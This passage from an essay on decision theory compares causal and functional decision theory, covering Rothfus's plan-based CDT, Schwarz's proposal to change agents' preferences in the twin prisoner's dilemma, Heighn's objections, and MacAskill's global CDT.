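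CDT goes wrong in Spencer's other case, which has several stages, because it treats a present act differently from a future one. Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, proposes a version of CDT that removes this difference. This answers cases like Spencer's, but Oesterheld and Conitzer's single sale would still need an answer because it involves no future act.

### Changing what people want

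Schwarz would address blackmail by giving people pride instead of a new decision theory, and he treats the twin prisoner's dilemma the same way. In his version, each prisoner gets one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. A prisoner who cares as much about her twin's sentence as her own should add the two together. If her twin stays silent, silence gives a total of two years and confessing gives ten. If her twin confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is never worse, so CDT permits it.

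With the dollar payoffs used for this problem earlier, cooperating costs the decider $1,000 and gives her twin $1,000,000 more, whatever the twin does. She will therefore prefer to cooperate if she cares about her twin's money more than a thousandth as much as her own.

Heighn objects that this doesn't solve the original problem. If a chess program plays badly, its programmer should improve how it chooses moves, and redefining the opening position as a win wouldn't help. The kind twins are playing a different game, and CDT still fails the selfish ones. Heighn also finds the changes ad hoc, because blackmail calls for pride or a taste for revenge instead of kindness.

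This is a fair criticism of Schwarz's advice to a selfish twin. She asked how to get a short prison sentence for herself, and telling her that she should have wanted something else doesn't answer her question. But Schwarz is explaining how someone, or evolution, might *build* successful people, and for that purpose he can choose what they want. He grants that purely selfish people in a world like ours might do better over their lives if they followed FDT, but he doesn't think this makes FDT's advice correct. The people built his way would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, though he thinks they would almost never meet such a predictor.

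### What the decider is choosing

MacAskill's global CDT suggests that both sides could be right, causal decision theorists about which acts are rational and defenders of FDT about what sort of person to be. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the two sides agree that it is good to be a one-boxer when the psychologist makes the prediction.

Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't accept those terms, because they also say that a woman who has never committed herself to anything should take one box after the psychologist has left. The agreement about dispositions doesn't always hold either. MacAskill says that being a cooperator is best if a person will play many prisoner's dilemmas, if her record affects whom she meets, or if others can read her character. If none of these conditions holds, and two women whose separate upbringings happened to make them reason alike play once, unobserved, for the usual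 payoffs, neither woman's character affects the other's. Global CDT therefore counts defecting as the better act and being a defector as the better disposition, while FDT tells both to cooperate.

Here the two sides disagree even though they are judging the same thing. A causal decision theorist thinks each cooperator could have had $1,000 more, because he imagines her defecting while the other woman's choice stays fixed. A defender of FDT lets both choices change together, so he doesn't think either woman could have had the extra $1,000.
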